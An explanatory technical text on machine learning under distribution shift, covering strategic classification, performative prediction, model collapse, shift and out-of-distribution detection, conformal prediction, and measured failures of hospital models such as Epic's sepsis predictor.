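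Suppose applicants with a credit score of at least 600 repay their loans and the rest don't. A loan is worth slightly more than $500 to each applicant. Applicants can raise their score by moving debts around, which costs $10 a point and doesn't affect whether they repay. They will therefore buy up to 50 points. If the lender publishes a threshold of 600, everyone with a score of 550 or more gets a loan, including some who won't repay. If it publishes 650, applicants between 600 and 649 buy the points they need and applicants below 600 find it too expensive, so the lender lends to exactly the people who will repay.

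The applicants who score between 600 and 649 pay for this accuracy. With one applicant at each score, they spend a total of $12,750 to qualify for loans they could have got without that spending if nobody could game the score. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives a similar example, in which fully qualified people must make an extra effort only because others might cheat.

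The problem is worse when raising a score costs one group more than another, because no single threshold then sorts both groups correctly. Someone with a score of 610 who pays $20 a point can afford only 25 more points and can't get a loan that they would have repaid, while someone with a score of 550 who pays $5 a point can get one.

Hardt and colleagues proved that an institution can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of changing features from x to x′ has the form max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)). Buying books fits this form, since going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Everyone who changes their features can then aim for the same x′, the cheapest one that the rule accepts. Under any rule, the people accepted are those whose c₁(x) is above some cutoff, so the institution only has to choose the cutoff. For general costs, even approximating the best achievable accuracy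 is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for large problems.

Institutions often keep their rules secret instead, but rules leak, and outsiders can infer them from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) shows that secrecy can also backfire when an institution sets its rule as if people knew it. Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 650 secret and applicants believe it is 649. Everyone between 600 and 648 then raises their score to 649, those already at 649 do nothing, and the lender rejects all 50 applicants even though they are qualified.

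### Gaming and improvement

The game judges decisions by the original features, so it treats every change as gaming, even a real improvement. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a rejected applicant to raise the prediction of a model that screens software engineers. A master's degree also raises the applicant's skill, while a tool that makes automatic daily contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, raises only the prediction. If $10 a point had bought a real ability to repay, everyone who reached 600 would have been a good borrower, and the threshold of 650 would have shut out applicants who could have improved enough.

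Gaming is a concept shift from the lender's point of view. With a threshold of 600 and one applicant at each original score, 51 applicants end up with a score of exactly 600, and only one of them will repay, whereas everyone with that score repaid before. Reweighting for covariate shift therefore can't correct for gaming. König and colleagues repeat a description of gaming as a change in the inputs alone, which doesn't fit this case.

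One defence is to use only features that cause the outcome. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, give the example of an insurer that sets prices by a car's safety features and color. Both may predict claims, but only the safety features affect them, so a model that ignores color gives drivers no reason to change it. But the discarded features can contain useful information. Kühne and colleagues show how to keep some of it by also using certain effects of the outcome that people can't manipulate. When the people responding have either of two common kinds of objective, the resulting predictor is at least as good as one that uses only causes.

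The distinction also matters when institutions advise the people they reject. If many applicants follow advice to be more active on GitHub, a retrained model may give that activity no weight and reject them again. König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only causes of the outcome.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a strategic rule on 1,557 smartphone owners recruited in Nairobi. Participants could install an app for about 16 weeks. It recorded how they used their phones, as the apps of Kenya's digital lenders do. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid weekly rewards instead.

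1. In weeks without incentives, they measured normal phone use and trained a standard linear rule to predict income, intelligence-test scores or overall phone activity.
2. In other weeks, they offered randomly assigned rewards for a single behavior, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how costly each behavior was to change.
3. Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. They randomly assigned people to the standard rule or a robust one, and either showed them the formula or kept it secret.

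The robust rule accounts for people's likely responses. If changing a behavior by d units costs ½αd² and the rule pays β per unit, a person does best to change it by β/α units. The standard income rule paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents per outgoing text. At the estimated costs (α = 0.591 for calls and 0.035 for texts), a typical participant would make one extra call but send 11 fewer texts. The robust rule paid nearly as much for calls but deducted only 0.107 cents per text.

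The table shows the typical error in the weekly payment (the root mean squared error), pooled over the three characteristics.

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to game | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward offered, formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Showing people the formula raised the standard rule's error by 23%. A later analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren and colleagues, 2025), reports an increase of 9.3% with the robust rule, so allowing for gaming removed 59% of the error that transparency added. The 59% has a 95% margin of error of about 37 percentage points, so the benefit could be much smaller or larger.

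The experiment is good evidence that an institution can measure how people respond to its rule and adjust the rule to account for it. It provides little evidence about whether phone use is a good basis for lending, since the standard linear model with 12 features explained only 2% of the variation in income. Participants also had weeks to learn to game the rules, while borrowers may have years. The researchers tried to compensate for this by discussing effective methods with participants at the start.

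Lenders more often rely on retraining. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining in a case they chose to show how it can fail. Gaming raised the standard rule's squared error from 0.27 to 3,961. Retraining on all past data eventually brought the error down to about 2, but took around a thousand rounds to get close to the robust rule's error. Retraining on only the latest data never settled, and alternated between high and low weights on the behavior easiest to game.

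### Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction can change an outcome even if nobody tries to game it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a navigation app that sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two hospital models. One predicts which patients will die, and if doctors withdraw life-saving treatment from those patients, the prediction can cause their deaths. The other predicts which patients will return after discharge, and extra care for those patients can prevent their return. Accuracy measured after deployment then makes the first model look better than it is and the second look worse.

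Perdomo and colleagues introduced a general framework for such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020), with strategic classification as a special case. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and let Q(θ) be the distribution that results from deploying that model. The model's performative risk is its expected loss under its own distribution:

PR(θ) = R_Q(θ)(θ)

A model is performatively stable if, under the distribution it produces, no other model has a lower risk, so retraining on that distribution leaves it unchanged. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's risk under the distribution that the same model would produce.

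Suppose a website publishes an estimate θ of the average rent for a type of apartment, in hundreds of dollars. Landlords take the estimate into account, so the average rent becomes 10 + 0.5θ. Under squared error, the best estimate is the average, so each retraining replaces θ with 10 + 0.5θ. If the first estimate is 0, the next four are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75. The distance to 20 halves each time, and 20 is the stable estimate because retraining leaves it unchanged.

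If landlords respond three times as strongly, the average becomes 10 + 1.5θ. The estimates are then 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, growing without limit. A stable estimate still exists mathematically, at −20, but each retraining moves the estimate further from it.

The general condition for convergence uses three numbers. The first, ε, is the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in θ, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. The second, γ, measures how sharply the loss curves as θ changes, and the third, β, how quickly the slope of the loss can change with the data or with θ. Retraining converges to a stable model if

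ε < γ/β

and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a factor of εβ/γ in each round. For squared error in the rent example, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. *Performative Prediction* shows that retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions fails.

A stable model isn't always the best one. Return to the average rent of 10 + 0.5θ, but suppose higher estimates also make rents more variable, with a variance of 2θ. The performative risk is the variance plus the squared gap between the estimate and the average:

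PR(θ) = 2θ + (10 − 0.5θ)²

The stable estimate of 20 has a risk of 40 + 0 = 40. An estimate of 16 has a risk of 32 + 4 = 36, the lowest possible. This estimate is deliberately lower than the average rent it would lead to, which is 18, so retraining would move it back towards 20.

Retraining can also stop at a stable model that is worse for the lender than another one. Suppose the lender starts with a threshold of 600 and retrains after each round of loans. Most applicants with a score exactly at the threshold default, so the lender raises the threshold by a point, and the next applicants aim a point higher. Once the threshold reaches 625, the applicants with exactly that score include 26 who repay and 25 who don't, so raising it again seems to exclude more good loans than bad ones. The lender therefore stays at 625 and makes 25 bad loans, although a threshold of 650 would have produced none.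 The qualified applicants are better off at 625, however, because they spend $3,250 on gaming instead of $12,750.

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that finding the optimal model is usually harder than finding a stable one, because it requires knowing how the distribution would respond to models that nobody has deployed. Decisions can also hide relevant data. A lender that started with a threshold of 700 would never see whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so retraining on its own loans would give it no reason to lower the threshold.

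### Learning before anyone responds

Every round of retraining exposes people to another imperfect model. In *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025) asked what a learner can guarantee using only i.i.d. data collected before deployment. A class of models is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm, given enough examples, very probably finds a model whose risk is close to the lowest in the class. Kirev and colleagues replaced the ordinary risk in this definition with performative risk.

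No algorithm can offer this guarantee if the response is arbitrary. The positive result covers responses of a known form. Let p be the probability, before deployment, that an input has label 1. After deployment, this probability becomes a₁p + a₂ if the model predicts 1 and a₃p + a₄ otherwise. Given the four constants, a learner can compute an unbiased estimate of any model's performative risk from the original data and choose the model with the lowest estimate. Kirev and colleagues prove that every class that is PAC-learnable in the ordinary sense is also PAC-learnable in this setting. They also extend the analysis to constants known only approximately and to some changes in the inputs.

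Even the best learnable predictor can be wrong most of the time. Suppose that predicting heavy traffic on a street halves its probability, while predicting light traffic raises the probability of heavy traffic from p to 0.8p + 0.2. If p is 0.6, "heavy" would be wrong 70% of the time and "light" 68% of the time, so "light" is the better prediction even though heavy traffic was originally more likely. The method also needs evidence about how people respond, and the Kenyan researchers had to run an experiment to get it.

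### Models trained on model output

People publish text and images produced by generative models, and developers may later collect them as training data. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues found that repeated training on model output makes the tails of the original distribution disappear, an effect they called model collapse (recounted in *Anchored or Drifting*, 2026).

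When a model is repeatedly refitted to its own output, its distribution can narrow. For example, we can draw 100 samples from a Gaussian, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, and repeat the process with 100 samples from the new one. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean is fitted to the samples, it is closer to them than the true mean is, and the estimate is on average only 99% of the true variance. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the original.

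A typical run ends even lower than the average, at about 13%, because a few runs with large variances pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance at 100%, but a typical run still falls to about 36%.

Rare words disappear for a similar reason. Suppose a word occurs once in a million words, and a model generates a million new words independently with the same frequencies. The word has a 37% chance of being absent from the new text. If it is absent, a model fitted to that text by word counts gives it probability zero, and it never returns. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time before a word disappears grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original text. For a Gaussian refitted each round to n samples from the previous fit, the standard deviation falls to nearly zero after roughly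 n rounds. Collapse in these simple cases is therefore slow when each round uses a lot of data.

Model collapse also depends on discarding the real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024), a reply to the warnings about collapse, reported that models can avoid it if synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them. The same calculation for the Gaussian shows how much this matters.

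| Data used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the previous model | 37% |
| 90 samples from the previous model and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| The original 100 real samples and all model samples so far | 98% |

In the last row, only 1% of the data are real by the hundredth round, but the expected variance would stay above 98% however long the process continued. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so its errors have less effect. The drawback is that the training set keeps growing.

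Accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where old human writing remains as new text is added. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) describes their argument and adds that the effect may be weaker in more realistic training. This is a good reason to doubt that collapse is inevitable, but the error can still be large even if it is bounded.

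The amount of real data a large model needs is less clear than in the Gaussian example. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites error bounds for generative models that require a non-negligible share of real data. It also describes collapse in image generators as a move from generalisation to memorisation. Choosing training images by an entropy-based criterion improved both generalisation and image quality, so it matters which synthetic data is used as well as how much.

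Most of these results concern a model that trains on its own output. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that researchers have done little work on the long-term effects of models training on one another's output. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that people also decide which outputs to publish and keep. Their choices could filter out a model's errors or further reduce the variety of its output. If people adopt phrases from model output, the distribution of human writing changes too, even if nobody retrains a model.

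## Detecting a shift and keeping error estimates valid

People who run a deployed model may want to know whether recent inputs as a group still follow P, whether a particular input is unlike the training data, or whether the model now makes more errors. The answers to these questions can differ. Anyone can tell the photographs with a yellow pixel from the training photographs, but a good model still classifies them correctly. When a hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, its records look the same as before, but the model is wrong more often.

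### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two batches would be if both came from the same distribution. A common version trains a classifier to tell the two batches apart, as in estimating importance weights, and tests it on inputs held back from both. If there is no shift, the classifier can do no better than chance. With 1,000 held-back inputs, half from each batch, chance alone gives an accuracy above 52.6% only about 5% of the time, so a higher score is evidence of a shift.

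With more data, the test detects smaller shifts, including harmless ones. With a million held-back inputs, a good enough classifier would almost certainly detect a total variation distance of 0.004, which can change the error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points. Few real deployments match P that closely, so with enough data the test detects a shift in nearly all of them.

A test on the inputs can also miss a harmful shift, because it can't detect a change in the rule from input to label. Running the test on the model's predictions instead filters out changes that don't affect them, such as the yellow pixel, but it can also filter out changes that should affect them.

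Repeated testing and data leakage also cause false alarms. A hospital that tests every day at the 5% level will get about 18 false alarms a year. With leakage, the classifier is tested on scans of patients it was also trained on, so it can succeed by recognising the patients.

### Scores for a single input

For one input there is no batch to compare, so a detector gives the input a score and flags it if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, group the usual scores by where they come from:

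- The classifier's output. The simplest score is the probability of the most likely class. The energy score uses the raw outputs f₁, f₂, … before the network turns them into probabilities, and equals −log Σ exp(f). Raw outputs of 10 and 0 give the same probabilities as 2 and −8, but the energies are about −10 and −2, so this score can register that the network responded weakly to everything.
- The network's internal features. The score is the distance to the nearest training examples or to the centre of the nearest class.
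- A generative model. The score is the probability that the model gives to the input, or the error it makes in reconstructing it.

The threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar is usually set using only familiar data. If few inputs are unfamiliar, most flags are false. For example, if 1% of X-rays are unfamiliar, and the threshold flags 90% of those and 5% of the familiar ones, only about 15% of the flagged X-rays are actually unfamiliar.

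It also matters whether an unfamiliar input is outside the conditions the system was designed for or only rare in the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its design conditions. A rare European sign is within them, but the model may have seen too few examples to learn it. One score could flag both signs, but the first calls for keeping the car out of China and the second for collecting more pictures.

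Jaziri and colleagues found that detectors trained on CIFAR-10 separated familiar from unfamiliar images well, but their scores for different kinds of unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. Someone using a detector therefore could not tell from the score whether to clean up an image, discard it or retrain.

### When unfamiliar images look more probable

A generative model estimates how probable each input is under P, but this estimate can fail to reveal a shift. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding by Nalisnick and colleagues that such models can assign higher likelihood to images from outside the training distribution than to familiar ones.

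The binary source with 10% ones showed how this can happen. Its most probable sequence is a thousand zeros, but we would never expect the source to produce it. Similarly, suppose a model treats the 10,000 pixels of an image as independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of an image, relative to the maximum, is minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. For familiar images this is −5,000, give or take about 70. Images with half the usual contrast average −1,250, so the model assigns them all a far higher density than any image it was trained on. These low-contrast images are nearer the peak of the density, but the region around the peak is so small that familiar images almost never fall there.

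One fix, based on typical sets, is to flag images whose likelihood is unusually high or low. This catches the low-contrast images but misses an image in which every pixel equals 1. That image's sum of squares is 10,000, a typical value, even though the model would never generate a blank image.

More generally, any single score misses some shifts if different inputs can share a score. Jaziri and colleagues extend an earlier proof of this. Moving probability between inputs with the same score changes the input distribution but not the score distribution, so a test that uses only the score detects such a shift no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has shifted.

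A related problem arises in text, where averaging the loss over a long sequence can hide an error. Veličković and colleagues prove that if a common type of transformer copies ever longer stretches of some bit string correctly and with certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average log loss on the correct answer goes to zero. Their example compares a string of zeros with the same string with a 1 at the end. The longer the string, the less that final bit affects the model's output. If the model copies a 1,000-bit string and assigns a probability of 0.001 to the correct last bit and nearly 1 to each of the other correct bits, its average loss is only about 0.007 nats per bit, but the copy is wrong.

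### Can anyone learn to detect the unfamiliar?

A detector has to recognise kinds of input it has never seen. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends their 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues asked when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the best detector in its class for every allowed pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions.

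No algorithm can learn the best detector for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. When the two distributions overlap, the best detector depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the overlap, and the training data contain no information about that. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks, ruling out overlap is enough only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are far too many possible images for it to help. Fang and colleagues also identify cases where learning is possible, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

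Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allow the amount of data needed to depend on the distribution. They show that detection can still be impossible if the only condition is that the distributions don't overlap, which disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. The reason is again that the same sample can fit two situations, and a new input comes from the training distribution in only one of them.

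Suppose instead that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept an input exactly when it lies within τ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the sample grows. But the data needed grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any feature, and τ is 0.1. Each training example then covers a width of 0.2 in each feature, so covering the whole range takes at least 5 examples with one feature and 9.8 million with ten.

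Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do well on benchmarks because the benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. This seems plausible, and is a reason to be wary of a detector that has been tested only on telling butterflies from trucks.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unfamiliar inputs matter mainly because the model may be wrong about them, so several methods try to estimate accuracy directly from unlabelled data. Average thresholded confidence uses labelled examples from P to choose a confidence cutoff so that the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is 92% accurate on these examples and 92% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.7, the cutoff is 0.7. If only 85% of predictions exceed 0.7 in deployment, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

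A second approach compares models with one another. On data sets where models' accuracies under P and Q fall on a line, the rates at which pairs of models agree under P and Q often fall on the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to predict accuracy under Q.

Both methods fail when models make the same mistakes with high confidence. For example, two networks that classify Colored MNIST images by color agree on every test image and are as confident as they were in training, but only 10% of their answers are right.

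In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 data sets with 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by true accuracy under Q. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is right, 0 means there is no relation, and a negative value means the order tends to be reversed. The last column counts the methods that scored above 0.7.

| Test data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
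|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Everyday images with new backgrounds (NICO++) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet, collected again | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 of 10 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| CelebA, blond men only | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 of 10 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

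Earlier work had mostly used artificial corruptions, where the methods look best. Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on subgroups to overconfidence, since a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women confidently classifies blond men as not blond. The failure did not occur when they ranked models on single categories of another data set, without a strong spurious feature. Some of the poor scores may also be noise, because the CelebA group has only 180 images and each model's measured accuracy therefore has a standard error of up to 3.7 points.

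A good ranking helps to choose among models, but deciding whether to switch one off requires an estimate of its error. Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025), in *ALSA*, report that estimates from the confidence threshold were off by an average of 1.3 points on newly collected CIFAR-10 images, and by nearly 6 on two samples of Amazon reviews with a different mix of groups. Averaging the model's confidence did better on the reviews, with errors of about 4 points. Liu and colleagues point out that predictions of one class may be reliable at a confidence level where predictions of another are often wrong, so a single cutoff is misleading when the mix of classes changes.

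The results in medicine are even weaker. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) ranked 44 chest X-ray models and found average correlations of only 0.38 for the confidence threshold and 0.32 for agreement. Their own method, which checks whether a model's outputs vary less between X-rays of one patient than between patients, averaged 0.72 without any data from the new hospitals. But they made this comparison themselves, and on three of the four new data sets the models' performance at the original hospital was at least as good a guide.

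### Prediction sets from ranks

Conformal prediction leaves the model unchanged and replaces each single answer with a set of answers large enough to contain the true one in a chosen share of cases, called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with developing the method in the early 2000s.

Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and the hospital has a calibration set of 999 past patients whose data it did not use to train the model.

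1. Compute the model's error for each of the 999 patients, ignoring the sign. These are the scores.
2. Sort them and take the 900th smallest, say 4 days.
3. For a new patient, predict an interval of 4 days either side of the model's answer.

The interval contains the true length of stay if the new patient's score is among the 900 smallest of all 1,000 scores. If the 1,000 patients are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties), so this happens with probability exactly 90%. In general, with n calibration cases and a target miss rate α, the cutoff is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest score.

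The argument holds even for a bad model, but its large errors make the intervals wide. The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. For one particular set of 999, coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%. An average of 90% could also mean 94% coverage for outpatients and 14% for the one patient in twenty in intensive care.

The ranks can also be used to check for a shift after every patient. Under exchangeability, each new score's rank among all the scores so far is uniform and independent of the earlier ranks. A gambler could start with $1 and bet, at odds that are fair for uniform ranks, that the new ranks will be high. If the patients are exchangeable, the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the patients have stopped being exchangeable, no matter how often someone has checked.

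### When the ranks are no longer uniform

If the calibration cases come from P and the new case from Q, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, because a miss is a 0–1 loss and its expected value can't change by more than that distance. If the target coverage is 90% and the distance is 0.05, coverage is still at least 85%.

Barber and colleagues extend this to data that drift, where every case may have its own distribution. They give the i-th calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and use a weighted cutoff. The loss of coverage is then at most

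Σ wᵢ d_TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where Z is the whole sequence of cases and Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new case and the i-th one swapped. For independent cases, each of these distances is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of the two swapped cases.

Suppose the distribution moves by 0.001 with every patient. With equal weights on the last 1,000 patients, the bound on the loss of coverage is 67 points, which is too large to be useful. If each patient instead gets 0.95 times the weight of the next more recent one, the bound is 3.7 points. The drawback is that the cutoff then depends on the equivalent of only about 39 patients. If there is no drift, the weights don't harm coverage. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal intervals fell well below their 90% coverage target for a long stretch, while the weighted ones stayed close to it.

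The bound still holds if the distances compare only the scores, and it is often much tighter. The yellow pixel puts the inputs at a distance of 1, but if the model ignores it, the scores keep their distribution and no coverage is lost. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) tightens the bound further by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which depends only on the probabilities of events of the form "the score is at most t".

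Fixed weights limit the damage from an unknown shift. If the shift is a known covariate shift, giving each score the importance weight Q(x)/P(x) corrects for it fully, as Tibshirani and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Suppose the 4-day interval misses 8% of outpatients and 48% of intensive-care patients. It misses 10% overall when 5% of patients are in intensive care, but 28% when half are. Weighting the scores raises the cutoff until the weighted share of misses is back to 10%.

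The weights have to be right, and the rule from input to label has to stay the same. Barber and colleagues note that if the data were already exchangeable, this kind of weighting can lose a guarantee that the plain method has. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) adds that the smaller effective sample size makes coverage more variable. Here the 999 patients have an effective sample size of about 190, so coverage for one calibration set would typically range from 86% to 94%. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the standard weights also assume that Q doesn't depend on the training data. If a model's results determine which cases come next, the weights need a different formula. For label shift, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version with weights based on the labels.

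### Widening the sets after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about the data but require the true answer after every prediction. Their method adjusts the miss level αₜ that it uses to set the cutoff:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the target, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A hit raises αₜ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

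The guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If αₜ drops below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so there can't be a miss and αₜ has to rise. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and αₜ has to fall. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total movement over T rounds is γ times the difference between the target and the actual number of misses. From a starting level of 0.1,

|average miss rate − 0.1| ≤ (0.9 + 0.005) / (0.005 T)

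For 10,000 rounds this is 0.0181. There will be between 819 and 1,181 misses, whatever the sequence, even if an adversary picks it.

But the guarantee constrains only the long-run average. The margin is 18 points for the first 1,000 rounds and over 100 points for the first 100, where the bound excludes nothing. Starting from 0.1, the method can miss 23 patients in a row before it outputs a set that contains everything. It can also miss every patient in a group that makes up less than a tenth of the total. Even without a model, one could achieve the right average by predicting a set that contains everything nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The method is worth using because its sets are usually a sensible size, which depends on the model and the score.

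A larger step adapts faster but makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès prove that if the shift is slow and the data follow a certain kind of Markov model, coverage at a typical time step is also close to the target. They tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. They display four on which a fixed miss level clearly failed, but report that the adaptive version did well on all 12. They also predicted votes in about 3,000 US counties, ordered by time zone to imitate an election night. With a fixed level, coverage dipped sharply whenever the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive version stayed near 90%. In many applications the answer doesn't arrive so promptly, and Gibbs and Candès leave that case as an open problem.

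### Letting the model adjust itself

Test-time adaptation uses unlabelled inputs to change the model during deployment. One common method recomputes the averages that a network uses to normalise its internal features. Another adjusts some of the network's parameters to make its predictions more confident.

Suppose a feature averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the model labels an image "cat" when the feature is positive. The model is right 97.7% of the time. A new camera adds 3 to every value, so the model labels everything "cat" and is right half the time. Subtracting the average of a large, balanced batch from each value brings accuracy back to 97.7%.

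If the camera hasn't changed but 90% of the batch are cats, the average is 0.8, and subtracting it leaves the typical cat at only 0.2. Accuracy then drops from 97.7% to about 69%. A change in the camera and a change in the mix of animals both move the average, so the average can't be used to tell which one happened. A similar problem arises in small batches, where the mix varies by chance, and in video that shows the same animal for minutes at a time.

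Training for confidence works when most predictions are right, because it moves the decision boundary away from dense clusters of inputs. When many predictions are wrong, it makes the model more confident in them, and repeated updates can end with the model giving every input the same label. The estimate based on the confidence threshold would then improve even though the model had become worse. Adaptation also invalidates a conformal cutoff computed with the old model, so a hospital that adapts its model needs fresh labelled cases to recalibrate. It can use the same cases to check whether the adaptation helped.

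## Measured failures in hospitals and on roads

A deployed system can fail because its model gives wrong answers, or because the answers arrive late, never arrive or lead to the wrong action. Accuracy measures only the first kind of failure, and usually only in cases where the model produced an answer.

### An X-ray network that recognised hospitals

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US institutions. Pneumonia appeared in about 34% of the images from one institution and about 1% of those from the other. The network's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was 0.93 on held-out images from those institutions and 0.82 on images from a third hospital system.

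The network could tell the first two institutions apart almost perfectly. Ranking images by institution alone, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.86 on the pooled data. The institution was therefore a spurious feature, and the failure was in the model itself. This was a research model, and testing it at a third site exposed the problem. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) mentions the model alongside a sepsis model that hospitals were already using.

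### A sepsis model and its successor

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed the model on records from three health systems and reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan in 2021, the AUC was 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests have given AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83.

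*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests two possible causes besides a poor fit to new hospitals. Epic had tested the model against labels that didn't follow a clinical definition of sepsis, so its tests didn't measure how well the model predicted sepsis as clinicians define it. The model also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the prescription comes too late to help much.

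Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train further on data from their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had done this. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, about as good as the 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The old version, running in the background at the same sites, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

To compare the sites, they set each alert threshold so that the model found 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. In the last column of the table, the excluded cases count as missed.

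| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | Share of all these cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

A hospital can't simply copy another hospital's threshold, since a score of 30 would raise an alert in Michigan but not at Emory. The excluded cases are a failure of the workflow, because the model needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in a patient's first hour, and some patients met the criteria for sepsis before they had one. Faster blood tests might have helped these patients, but a better model with the same inputs would not have.

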